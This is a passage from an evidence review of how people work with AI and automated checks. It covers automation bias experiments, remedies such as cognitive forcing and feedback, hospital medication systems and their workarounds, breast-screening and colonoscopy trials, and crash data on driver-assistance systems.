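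*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to early 2025 with 19,774 participants. Most experimenters counted how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, but some counted how often people switched their answers, and others estimated how much weight people gave the advice. In one of the starker results, wrong automated diagnoses cut the accuracy of 30 doctors reading heart tracings, from 85% to 42% among trainee cardiologists and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

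Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, add that few studies reported a statistical comparison with people working without the machine. Without that comparison, errors people would have made on their own are counted as caused by the machine.

The reviews agree more on what raises the risk. Goddard and colleagues named workload, difficult tasks, time pressure and a general tendency to trust. Parasuraman and Manzey had linked complacency to competing tasks. But Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias when people had only one task, typically diagnosis, and checking the machine's answer was hard, so even a radiologist with nothing else to do can be at risk.

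Romeo and Conti also report that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it. In an experiment in which 9,000 people identified aircraft, those who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to relying on it the right amount. Professional experience gave the most consistent, though incomplete, protection across the studies.

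Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included 124 police officers, instead tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought. This would need a different remedy from automation bias, because people who use advice to confirm their own view will ignore a correct warning as readily as a wrong one.

### Explanations and confidence displays

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither AI explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations are meant to give the reviewer some reasoning to check, and confidence scores to show which answers need checking. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis.

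Romeo and Conti describe why explanations can fail. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps showing where the AI had found something suspicious improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. In other experiments, researchers found that complicated explanations overloaded people and that very simple ones misled them most. People often trusted an answer because it came with an explanation.

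But some explanations do help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than doctors without the model, and 7.2% more accurate than doctors who saw only its answer. Doctors who saw a list of alternative diagnoses were no more accurate than those who saw only the answer. Romeo and Conti cite a maze-solving experiment with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Both results fit the hypothesis in the previous section that advice helps more when it is easier to check.

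### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing tries to get people to put in more effort instead of giving them more information. The standard test is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe. The 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In three versions of the task, people had to ask for the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Two other versions showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty.

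The forcing versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and people did about as well as with the other versions when the suggestion was right. The correction rate rose without a visible rise in harmful overrides, and review needs both. People liked these versions less, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from them. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer could well pick one that leaves more errors.

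Later tests of having people answer before seeing the AI's answer had mixed results. People judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to side with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. Among 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, however, overall accuracy was better when the doctors saw the AI's reading first, even though its errors then influenced them more. Doctors who gave their own reading first sometimes clung to it when the AI disagreed, or became too trusting when it agreed. Forcing people to answer first also failed in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, where participants lost confidence in their own answers.

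The procedure seems to help people keep a good first judgement, but not to form one. In another experiment that asked for an initial judgement, people with less time for the final decision followed the AI more, while people with longer to study the case beforehand trusted themselves more. A clinic that requires a first reading without allowing extra time may therefore benefit little.

### Warnings, general and specific

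Employers often rely on the cheaper method of reminding staff that the machine can be wrong and that they are responsible. In an experiment on choosing job candidates that Romeo and Conti cite, people who learned about possible errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. *Check the box!* reports that in flight simulators, responsibility for accuracy did reduce automation bias, as did a briefing on that bias, but adding a second crew member did not.

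*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings specific to each case. In the study, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Doctors randomly assigned to one group saw only the recommendations. Those in the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light.

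Doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9, which is a useful gain if it holds up. The score covers all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from trusting right advice. In an earlier trial with a similar design, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations lowered scores by nearly 12 points.

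The researchers averaged ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors therefore received a second AI assessment as well as a nudge, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The planted errors may also have favoured the method, because a model will often disagree with an error it did not write. Shi and colleagues found that models tend to share their natural errors, so the light might well be green when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own.

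### Letting people learn from results

Most participants in these experiments never found out whether they had been right to overrule the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examines the practice and feedback offered in the experiments from the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session, no practice trials and 30 test cases. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people saw the correct answer after each case.

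The table gives their estimates of synergy, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Experiments | With correct answers shown | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (98) | −0.17 (272) |
| Those where the AI explained itself | 0.30 (24) | −0.31 (148) |

Feedback made little difference without explanations, plausibly because an explanation shows which features the AI used, and the correct answer then shows whether those features were a good guide. After enough cases, a person may learn that the AI's reasoning is sound for one kind of bird and poor for another. Without feedback, a person can't learn this from an explanation, and the explanation may only make the AI's answer more persuasive.

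This evidence is promising but weak. The estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect did stay the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other study features one at a time. The subject of the feedback also seems to matter. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which feedback about whether participants trusted the system the right amount did not help them.

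Many workplaces cannot supply the feedback. A radiologist who overrules a program and clears a mammogram may learn a year later that the woman had cancer, or may never find out. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A hospital could partly make up for this by having radiologists practice regularly on old cases with known outcomes.

### Showing advice selectively, or dividing the task

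All the remedies above leave one person reviewing every answer. Another approach is to show the AI's advice only where it is likely to help. The X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports trying this, because the AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident and hurt them when it was not.

Suppose a program has high confidence in its readings of 800 out of 1,000 scans and low confidence in the other 200. A radiologist working alone misreads 10% of the high-confidence scans and 25% of the low-confidence ones, which makes 130 errors. If the program advises her on every scan, she misreads 5% of the high-confidence scans but 35% of the low-confidence ones, which makes 110 errors. If it advises her only on the high-confidence scans, she misreads 5% of those and 25% of the rest, which makes 90 errors.

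The figures are invented, and they assume that withholding advice does not itself affect the radiologist. It might, because the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment missed more cancers when the AI had flagged nothing. The radiologist would have to know that a blank screen means "uncertain", not "clear". The program's confidence must also be a good guide to where advice helps, and the routing rules that Shi and colleagues tried did not on average beat the better single source. No trial described here has compared selective advice with advice on every case.

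Another approach is to divide the task between person and machine in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving AI only the parts it clearly does better. This stops people from overriding the machine's right answers on those parts, but also from correcting its mistakes. If a program measures a tumour correctly 98% of the time and a doctor interprets the measurement correctly 95% of the time, both steps go right in about 93% of cases. If the doctor also did the measuring and got it right 90% of the time, the figure would be about 86%. Both figures assume that the two steps are independent.

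Only three of the 106 experiments pooled in 2024 divided the work like this. Their average g for synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the effect could be negative or positive. The 2026 update reports that some division of labour was associated with both larger gains over people alone and better results on synergy. It is the only remedy linked to both in the pooled data, but the finding has the same weakness as the one on explanations, since tasks that are easy to divide may simply suit AI better.

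### Letting the machine check the person

The order can also be reversed, so that the person does the work and the machine checks it for errors. The person then forms a judgement before seeing any advice, as in cognitive forcing, and the machine does the tedious work of checking everything.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how many errors such a checker finds. He took ten published psychology papers and planted ten errors in each, some by changing the text and some by deleting important passages. He then asked language models and two commercial reviewing tools to find them. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

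The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. No system flagged the omission, though he thinks a careful human reviewer would. AI systems, like the people who depend on them, can therefore make omission errors by failing to notice what is missing.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. On average, about seven of those matched a planted error. Some of the others must concern real flaws in the original papers, and some are probably wrong, but nobody measured how many were false alarms. At five minutes a comment, an author would need more than four hours to go through the comments on one paper. The eleven systems that Litvak lists made 3,641 comments, so catching 93 errors would take a lot of human sorting, even allowing for overlap. The author can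 also ignore a correct comment or "fix" something that was right, so the correction rate and the harmful override rate now measure how the author responds to the checker.

Litvak used a language model to score the catches and only spot-checked the errors and the scoring. He also made the errors harder after models found nearly all of the first set, so the 71% doesn't estimate how many ordinary mistakes a checker would find. He reports that another group recovered 71.6% of planted errors across eight subject areas. Catching most of a set of difficult errors for about 30 cents a paper is still useful if a person has time to review the false alarms.

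### After the first session

Most of these remedies have been tested for an hour or two, while a doctor may use the same program for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 considered whether people change as they get used to the advice.

They separate several effects that a single comparison combines. The *immediate effect* is what happens when someone receives advice for the first time. The *habituation effect* is the difference between a person who has had advice all along and one who is getting it for the first time. The *global effect* is the sum of these two, and compares always having the advice with never having had it. The *skilling effect* is the difference between a long-time user working on a case without the advice and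 someone who never had it. If it is negative, the long-time user has lost skill.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter.

| Doctors | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 88% |
| Using it after six months | 84% |
| After six months, on a case without it | 76% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points, which is what a one-session experiment would measure. Habituation reduces that gain by 4 points, so the lasting benefit is 4 points. The skilling effect is a loss of 4 points.

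A longer trial can still overstate the benefit of the advice. Researchers often decide at random, case by case, whether a doctor sees it. If seeing it on half the cases changes doctors as much as seeing it on all of them, such a trial would find 84% with the advice and 76% without it after six months. That is an apparent benefit of 8 points, but 4 of them would come from the decline in the doctors' unaided performance.

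The change could also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model three patterns: growing automation bias, growing alert fatigue (in which people start to ignore warnings), and gradual learning about when the advice is good. One-session experiments would overstate the long-run benefit in the first two and understate it in the third. They would also miss any decline in how well the remedies work. People may pay less attention to a traffic light in its hundredth week than in its first hour, and those required to give a first answer can start making quick guesses.

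Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the effects by randomly assigning people to have the advice throughout, never have it, start at different times, or lose it at different times. Comparing people who have just started using the advice with long-time users on the same day shows habituation, and comparing people who have just lost it with people who never had it shows any loss of skill. An employer would have to withhold the tool from some staff for months and take it away from others, which is harder to arrange than a short laboratory study.

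## Trials and records from hospitals and clinics

Hospitals have used automated checks on medication for decades, so their records show how staff treat such a system long after they first use it. A doctor writes a drug order, someone copies it into the nurses' record, a pharmacist supplies the drug and a nurse gives it to the patient. The nurse's errors are the most likely to reach the patient, because nobody checks the drug after the nurse.

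### Scanning the drug and the patient

With a bar-code system, the nurse scans the drug's label and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the doctor's order. If the drug, dose, patient or time does not match, it shows a warning. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), by Eric Poon and colleagues, reports a study of such a system at one teaching hospital. Orders also went electronically into the nurses' record, so nobody had to copy them. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the system.

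| Error | Rate without the system | Rate with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| The same, if it could have harmed the patient | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Copying the order | 6.1% | 0% |

Copying errors disappeared because nobody copied orders any more. This comes close to the strongest claim, that error can fall to zero, but the hospital had to take people out of that step to do it. Even so, if half of the 3,082 orders the researchers reviewed came from units with the system, the true error rate could have been as high as about 0.2% without any errors appearing in the sample.

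Errors fell by about two-fifths at the step the scanner checks, which a nurse still carries out, but they remained common. The scanner probably could not have caught some of them. A matching scan shows only that the nurse is giving what the doctor ordered, so if the doctor ordered ten times the right dose, the scan will still match. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so the units may also have improved for other reasons.

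### Errors that electronic prescribing added

Electronic prescribing works earlier, when the doctor orders the drug. The doctor types the order, which removes bad handwriting and gets the order to the pharmacy at once. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005), a briefing by a University of Pennsylvania sociologist, reports that early studies credited such systems with cutting medication errors by 17% to 81%, though most counted potential errors instead of actual ones.

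*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) identified 22 ways in which a hospital's prescribing software could contribute to an error. The researchers interviewed and shadowed staff at a large teaching hospital and surveyed 261 junior doctors.

One problem was that the screen showed doses based on what the pharmacy kept in stock. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered that as the normal dose. This is a mistake in Reason's sense, since the doctor orders what she intends to order. A blank paper form would not have shown them the wrong dose. In the survey, 73% of the junior doctors had used the display within the past three months to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

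Other errors arose because the software split up what doctors thought of as one task. Changing a dose meant entering the new order and separately cancelling the old one, so a doctor who forgot to cancel left the patient on both. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and some of them did not show the patient's name. An intern who entered an order for "tomorrow" just after midnight delayed it by a day.

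The allergy warnings show how an automated check can weaken a human one. They appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, and junior doctors told Koppel and colleagues that the late warnings encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacist. On some orders, the hospital was relying mainly on the pharmacist, even though the doctor and the software were also meant to check for allergies.

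The study recorded how often staff met these risks but did not compare error rates with those under a paper system, so it cannot show whether errors rose or fell overall. Critics pointed out at the time that it covered one hospital, which had since replaced the system, and that the technology dated from the late 1960s. Doctors probably still read a number on a screen as a recommendation, though. Koppel advised hospitals to keep testing such systems while they are in use because every change to them creates new risks.

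### Working around the scanner

The bar-code scanner only warns, so a nurse can give the drug anyway. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) found 15 kinds of workaround across five hospitals. In one month's records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they gave.

Many of the reasons were practical. Labels were torn, scanner batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some computer carts did not fit in patients' rooms, so nurses scanned the drugs in the corridor and took the scanner to the bedside, where they could not see warnings on the cart's screen. In other cases the software was wrong. When the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg order, the scanner might accept only one 40 mg tablet. A nurse who overrode the scanner gave the right dose, and a rule against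 all overrides would have delayed it.

A more dangerous workaround was to print copies of patients' wristband codes and attach them to a door frame, a cart or a nurse's belt ring. The nurse could then scan a code without waking the patient or entering the room. The software would report a match even if the wrong patient was in the bed, and the record would look as though the nurse had followed the procedure. Override counts therefore understate how often nurses skip the check.

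Direct observation finds far more workarounds. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), observers in Dutch hospitals watched nurses give 5,793 doses and saw workarounds in about two-thirds of them. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. A later analysis of the same observations, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, reports a workaround rate of 62.7%.

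The workarounds may not have caused all the extra errors. Workarounds were much more common in the evening round than in the morning, and whatever led nurses to skip steps in the evening could also have caused their errors. Also, 78% of the errors were doses that the patient never received, and a scanner cannot check a drug that nobody picks up.

Workarounds are violations in the classification used earlier, and the nurses usually know it. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, a more recent study of electronic medication systems, observers saw nurses leave the computer in the corridor and memorise the drugs or the patient's details. Carts that fit through the door would probably do more to prevent this than retraining.

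### Breast screening with fewer readers

The best evidence on AI with real patients comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms in the AI group, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores and the program's marks on suspicious areas.

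The main worry was that cancers missed at screening would appear later. An interval cancer is one that causes symptoms after a woman's clear result and before her next screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of the completed trial.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
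| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, but it does not establish whether it was better.

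The first two rows add up to nearly 8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and under 7 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found with AI did not show up as interval cancers in the other group. Some would presumably have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating them would be a different kind of error. The trial did not measure deaths or such overdiagnosis.

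MASAI also compared two ways of organising the work, rather than the same radiologists with and without AI. The AI arrangement needed 44% fewer readings, about 1.1 per woman instead of two, so only about one woman in nine got a second reader. The program's marks may have helped the radiologists see cancers. But its scores were also used to send the scans most likely to show cancer to a second reader, and the first reader could use them to decide which scans deserved more time. If people miss fewer targets when targets are common, as the luggage and mammogram experiments suggest, a second reader would do better with that smaller, riskier pile even without the marks. The trial cannot show how much each of these contributed.

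PRAIM, a 2025 German study by Nora Eisemann and colleagues, is of some use here because two radiologists still read every scan. It covered about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites. For each scan, a radiologist could choose to use a viewer in which AI marked clearly normal mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, the viewer's safety net prompted the radiologist to look again.

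Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the viewer, and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rate was slightly lower with the viewer. The safety net prompted radiologists about 4,000 times. They accepted just over a quarter of the prompts, and those led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. Still, much of the gain seems to have come from having the AI check the radiologist's finished reading, the reversed order described in the previous section.

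PRAIM was not randomised. The radiologists chose when to use the viewer, and they may have used it more for certain kinds of scan. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, which protects against bias less well than random assignment does. MASAI found an effect in the same direction, and its random assignment rules out this kind of selection.

Neither study reports how the program would have performed without a radiologist, so they are evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. Some eye clinics have a program read the images without a specialist. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, one such program detected 87.2% of cases of retinal damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. The program met the US regulator's targets but still missed about one case in eight.

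### An AI check in Nairobi

Finding a tumour on a scan is a narrow task, and the earlier trial of GPT-4 with written cases suggested that doctors gain less from AI in open-ended diagnosis. A study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, is more encouraging. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It ran in the background while the clinician filled in the patient's record, and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether the model found a problem. Clinicians received this advice without asking for it and could ignore it.

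In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians who had the AI Consult tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

In an early phase, clinicians often finished a visit with a red signal still showing. This became much less common after Penda coached them and followed up on how they used the tool. Over time they also triggered fewer red signals, which suggests they were learning from it. Part of the benefit therefore depended on managers paying attention to whether staff used the tool, so a hospital buying similar software might not get the same benefit.

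OpenAI had an interest in the result. The reviewers also judged written records, so the tool could have appeared to reduce clinicians' errors when it had only improved their notes. When Penda contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PATH, a global health non-profit, later set up a randomised trial with Penda to measure patients' outcomes directly.

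### A chatbot that sees the patient first

In both Kenya and Germany, the clinician could form a view before seeing the AI's objections. With PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, the AI's view comes first. It interviews the patient before the appointment and writes the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. One would expect some specialists to adopt the report's conclusions as their own, given the experiments on automation bias.

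*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the chatbot PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The trial randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading PreA's report. Their consultations then took 3.1 minutes with patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes with patients who had not used it. Help from staff made no detectable difference to consultation length.

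The researchers checked for copying by testing whether a classifier could tell the specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on the other patients. The classifier did little better than guessing, and the notes did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

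The result makes wholesale copying of the chatbot's text unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against automation bias, because a specialist can accept a diagnosis and still write it down in their usual few words. If PreA was usually right, a doctor who always deferred to it would record much the same diagnoses as one who worked them out alone. The two would differ on the cases PreA got wrong, which the researchers did not analyse separately.

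In a comparison of the PreA reports with the specialists' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 67% of cases. For each part of the consultation compared, the reports and notes disagreed in under 6% of cases, and in the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare. Agreement could be high because the chatbot was good and the doctors judged independently, or because the chatbot was only fair and the doctors deferred to it. Telling which would require an independent judgement of the right diagnosis, which the comparison did not include.

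### What happens without the AI

Bainbridge predicted that operators' skills would fade when a machine did their work. Researchers can test this in colonoscopy because there is a standard measure of doctors' performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights possible growths on the live video raises the rate. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, the rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. In another with 1,058 patients, it was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Most of the extra growths found in the first trial were small, and neither trial followed patients long enough to count cancers.

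In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who were used to the software performed procedures without it. They compared records from four centres in Poland for the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 patients afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

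If this is a loss of skill, it is a large one after three months. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the rate. Once the software was introduced, somebody decided which procedures would go ahead without it, and the patients in those procedures may have been less likely to have adenomas. When the study appeared, Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the centres were carrying out far more colonoscopies in the second period, so a heavier workload may have lowered the rate.

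Another of the study's results fits these objections. In the second period, the same centres found adenomas in about 25% of patients when they used AI, also below the earlier 28.4%. Judging by the randomised trials, AI should have clearly raised the rate. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the patients and working conditions had changed. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

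Settling whether medical AI causes deskilling would require the study design Wang and Baiocchi proposed, in which some doctors lose the software at random and others never have it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature until August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured deskilling from medical AI. The only warning sign so far comes from one country and one procedure, and there is no evidence on whether the loss would last or how quickly practice would restore the skill.

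How much deskilling matters also depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Suppose a clinic's adenoma detection rate rose by 14 percentage points in procedures with AI, as in the first trial, and fell by 6 points in those without it. The clinic would still find adenomas in more patients than before if it used AI in more than three procedures in ten. The loss would fall on patients treated when the software was down, or at a hospital that could not afford it.

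### Why trials and planted errors disagree

In laboratory experiments, wrong advice from AI made radiologists much less accurate. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it and did not miss more. The same radiologists could produce both results, because wrong advice is much rarer in screening than in the experiments.

Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers in the eye-tracking experiment found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Suppose that, of the cancers the AI flags, readers find 74% alone and 85% with its help. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cancers, first for an AI that misses 100 of them and then for one that misses 500, as in an experiment with many planted errors.

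| Cancers found, out of 1,000 | AI misses 100 | AI misses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 737 | 725 |
| With AI, among those it flags | 765 | 425 |
| With AI, among those it misses | 39 | 195 |
| With AI, total | 804 | 620 |

The readers behave the same way in both columns, but the AI leads them to find 67 more cancers in the first and 105 fewer in the second. At these rates, the AI does harm once it misses more than about a quarter of cancers. The 74%, the 85% and the number of cancers missed in the first column are invented, and were chosen to give a result close to MASAI's, so the match is not evidence that the real rates are similar. But the example shows that a strong automation bias is compatible with a good trial result.

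The bias could be even stronger in practice, where AI errors are rarer and so perhaps easier to miss. If the readers in the first column found only 20% of the cancers that the AI missed, the total would be 785, still well above 737.

However, the trial average hides the cancers that readers miss because of AI. In the first column, the readers gain 99 cancers they would have missed and lose 32 they would have found. A trial reports only the difference, a net gain of 67, and nobody can tell which of the women with interval cancers are among the 32. A hospital that looks only at the average has no reason to reduce these losses, although finding half of the 32 would raise the net gain by almost a quarter. Trials also tend to be large enough to detect the expected benefit but seldom large enough to detect a particular harm, so their lack of strong evidence of harm is only mildly reassuring.

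The argument is weakest in its premise that AI errors are rare in real use. A screening program would be wrong far less often than the suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but other products can be wrong often. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a model from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's suggestions seem much less artificial when products in use are wrong this often.

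Clinicians using the model could not easily tell that most of its alerts were false, because each saw one alert at a time, and a false alert about one patient is no evidence about the rest. Errors in what a program is designed to predict are hard to notice for the same reason. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited software that picked patients for extra care, using past spending on each patient as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked the Black patients as less in need. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers had made a human error in choosing what to predict, and a doctor reviewing the list one patient at a time could not have corrected it.

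## Road crashes with more and less human driving

Few hospital studies show what a program would have done without a doctor. Driving allows a fuller comparison because cars on public roads now divide the driving between person and machine in three ways. In most new cars, the person drives and the machine brakes in an emergency. With partial automation, the machine steers and controls the speed while the person supervises. In a robotaxi, nobody in the car drives. The three kinds of car travel on different roads and have different drivers, so their crash rates can't be ranked directly, but researchers have compared each with ordinary driving.

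### The person drives and the machine brakes

Automatic emergency braking detects that a collision is close and brakes if the driver has not. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 44% with older versions of the system and 53% with newer ones. For rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction across all versions was 55%.

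The researchers did not know how far each vehicle had driven, so they compared crashes that the system should prevent with crashes that it should not affect, such as those in which another driver hits the car from behind. If, for every 100 times that others hit them, cars without the system hit others 100 times and cars with it hit others 51 times, the reduction is 49%. This method would overstate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more drivers to run into the car from behind. But PARTS also counted every vehicle built with the system, including any whose owner had switched it off, which would understate the benefit.

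The arrangement avoids several problems from the monitoring experiments. The driver keeps driving, so he doesn't spend long periods watching a machine. The sensor is unaffected by a phone call that distracts him, so the two are less likely to fail together than two readers of the same blurred scan. And because the machine acts only when a crash is imminent, it has few chances to interfere with good driving.

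Other forms of assistance have had much smaller effects. Pedestrian emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5%. Lane-departure warnings alone made no significant difference to how often cars ran off the road, but warnings combined with automatic steering corrections reduced these crashes by 5.3%. Even halving rear-end crashes would prevent only about one crash in eight, because they make up about a quarter of all crashes, according to the robotaxi company Waymo.

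### The machine drives and the person supervises

Partial automation keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president, David Harkey, called it a convenience feature "like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

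*Convenience or safety system?* (2024) examined BMWs from model years 2013–2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention. Nissans with partial automation crashed less on freeways, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely use the automation, so something else about these cars or their owners may explain the difference.

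An earlier, more favourable bulletin from HLDI, the institute's sister organisation, took early insurance data as evidence that Nissan's system was preventing crashes, though it called for more research into how. As CleanTechnica (2024) notes, insurance claims do not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so a real benefit on freeways could be hidden by claims for low-speed collisions. PARTS's police data also do not show whether the system was on, but they support the institute's less favourable finding. Vehicles with lane warnings and steering corrections ran off the road 5.3% less often than unequipped vehicles, and those that also had automatic lane centring did no better, at 4.4%.

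These results show no clear extra benefit, but they are not evidence of harm. The comparison cars often already had emergency braking or lane-departure prevention, so their drivers were harder to outperform than drivers with no help.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which ran from 2021 to 2024, shows how driver supervision can fail. The agency examined 956 crashes and found that 467 fitted patterns of concern. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for such a permissive system.

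Tesla recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had also crashed. Neither the recall nor the inquiry shows how Autopilot affects the crash rate. The investigation started from crashes, so it could not count those Autopilot had prevented, and it did not compare crashes per mile with and without the system.

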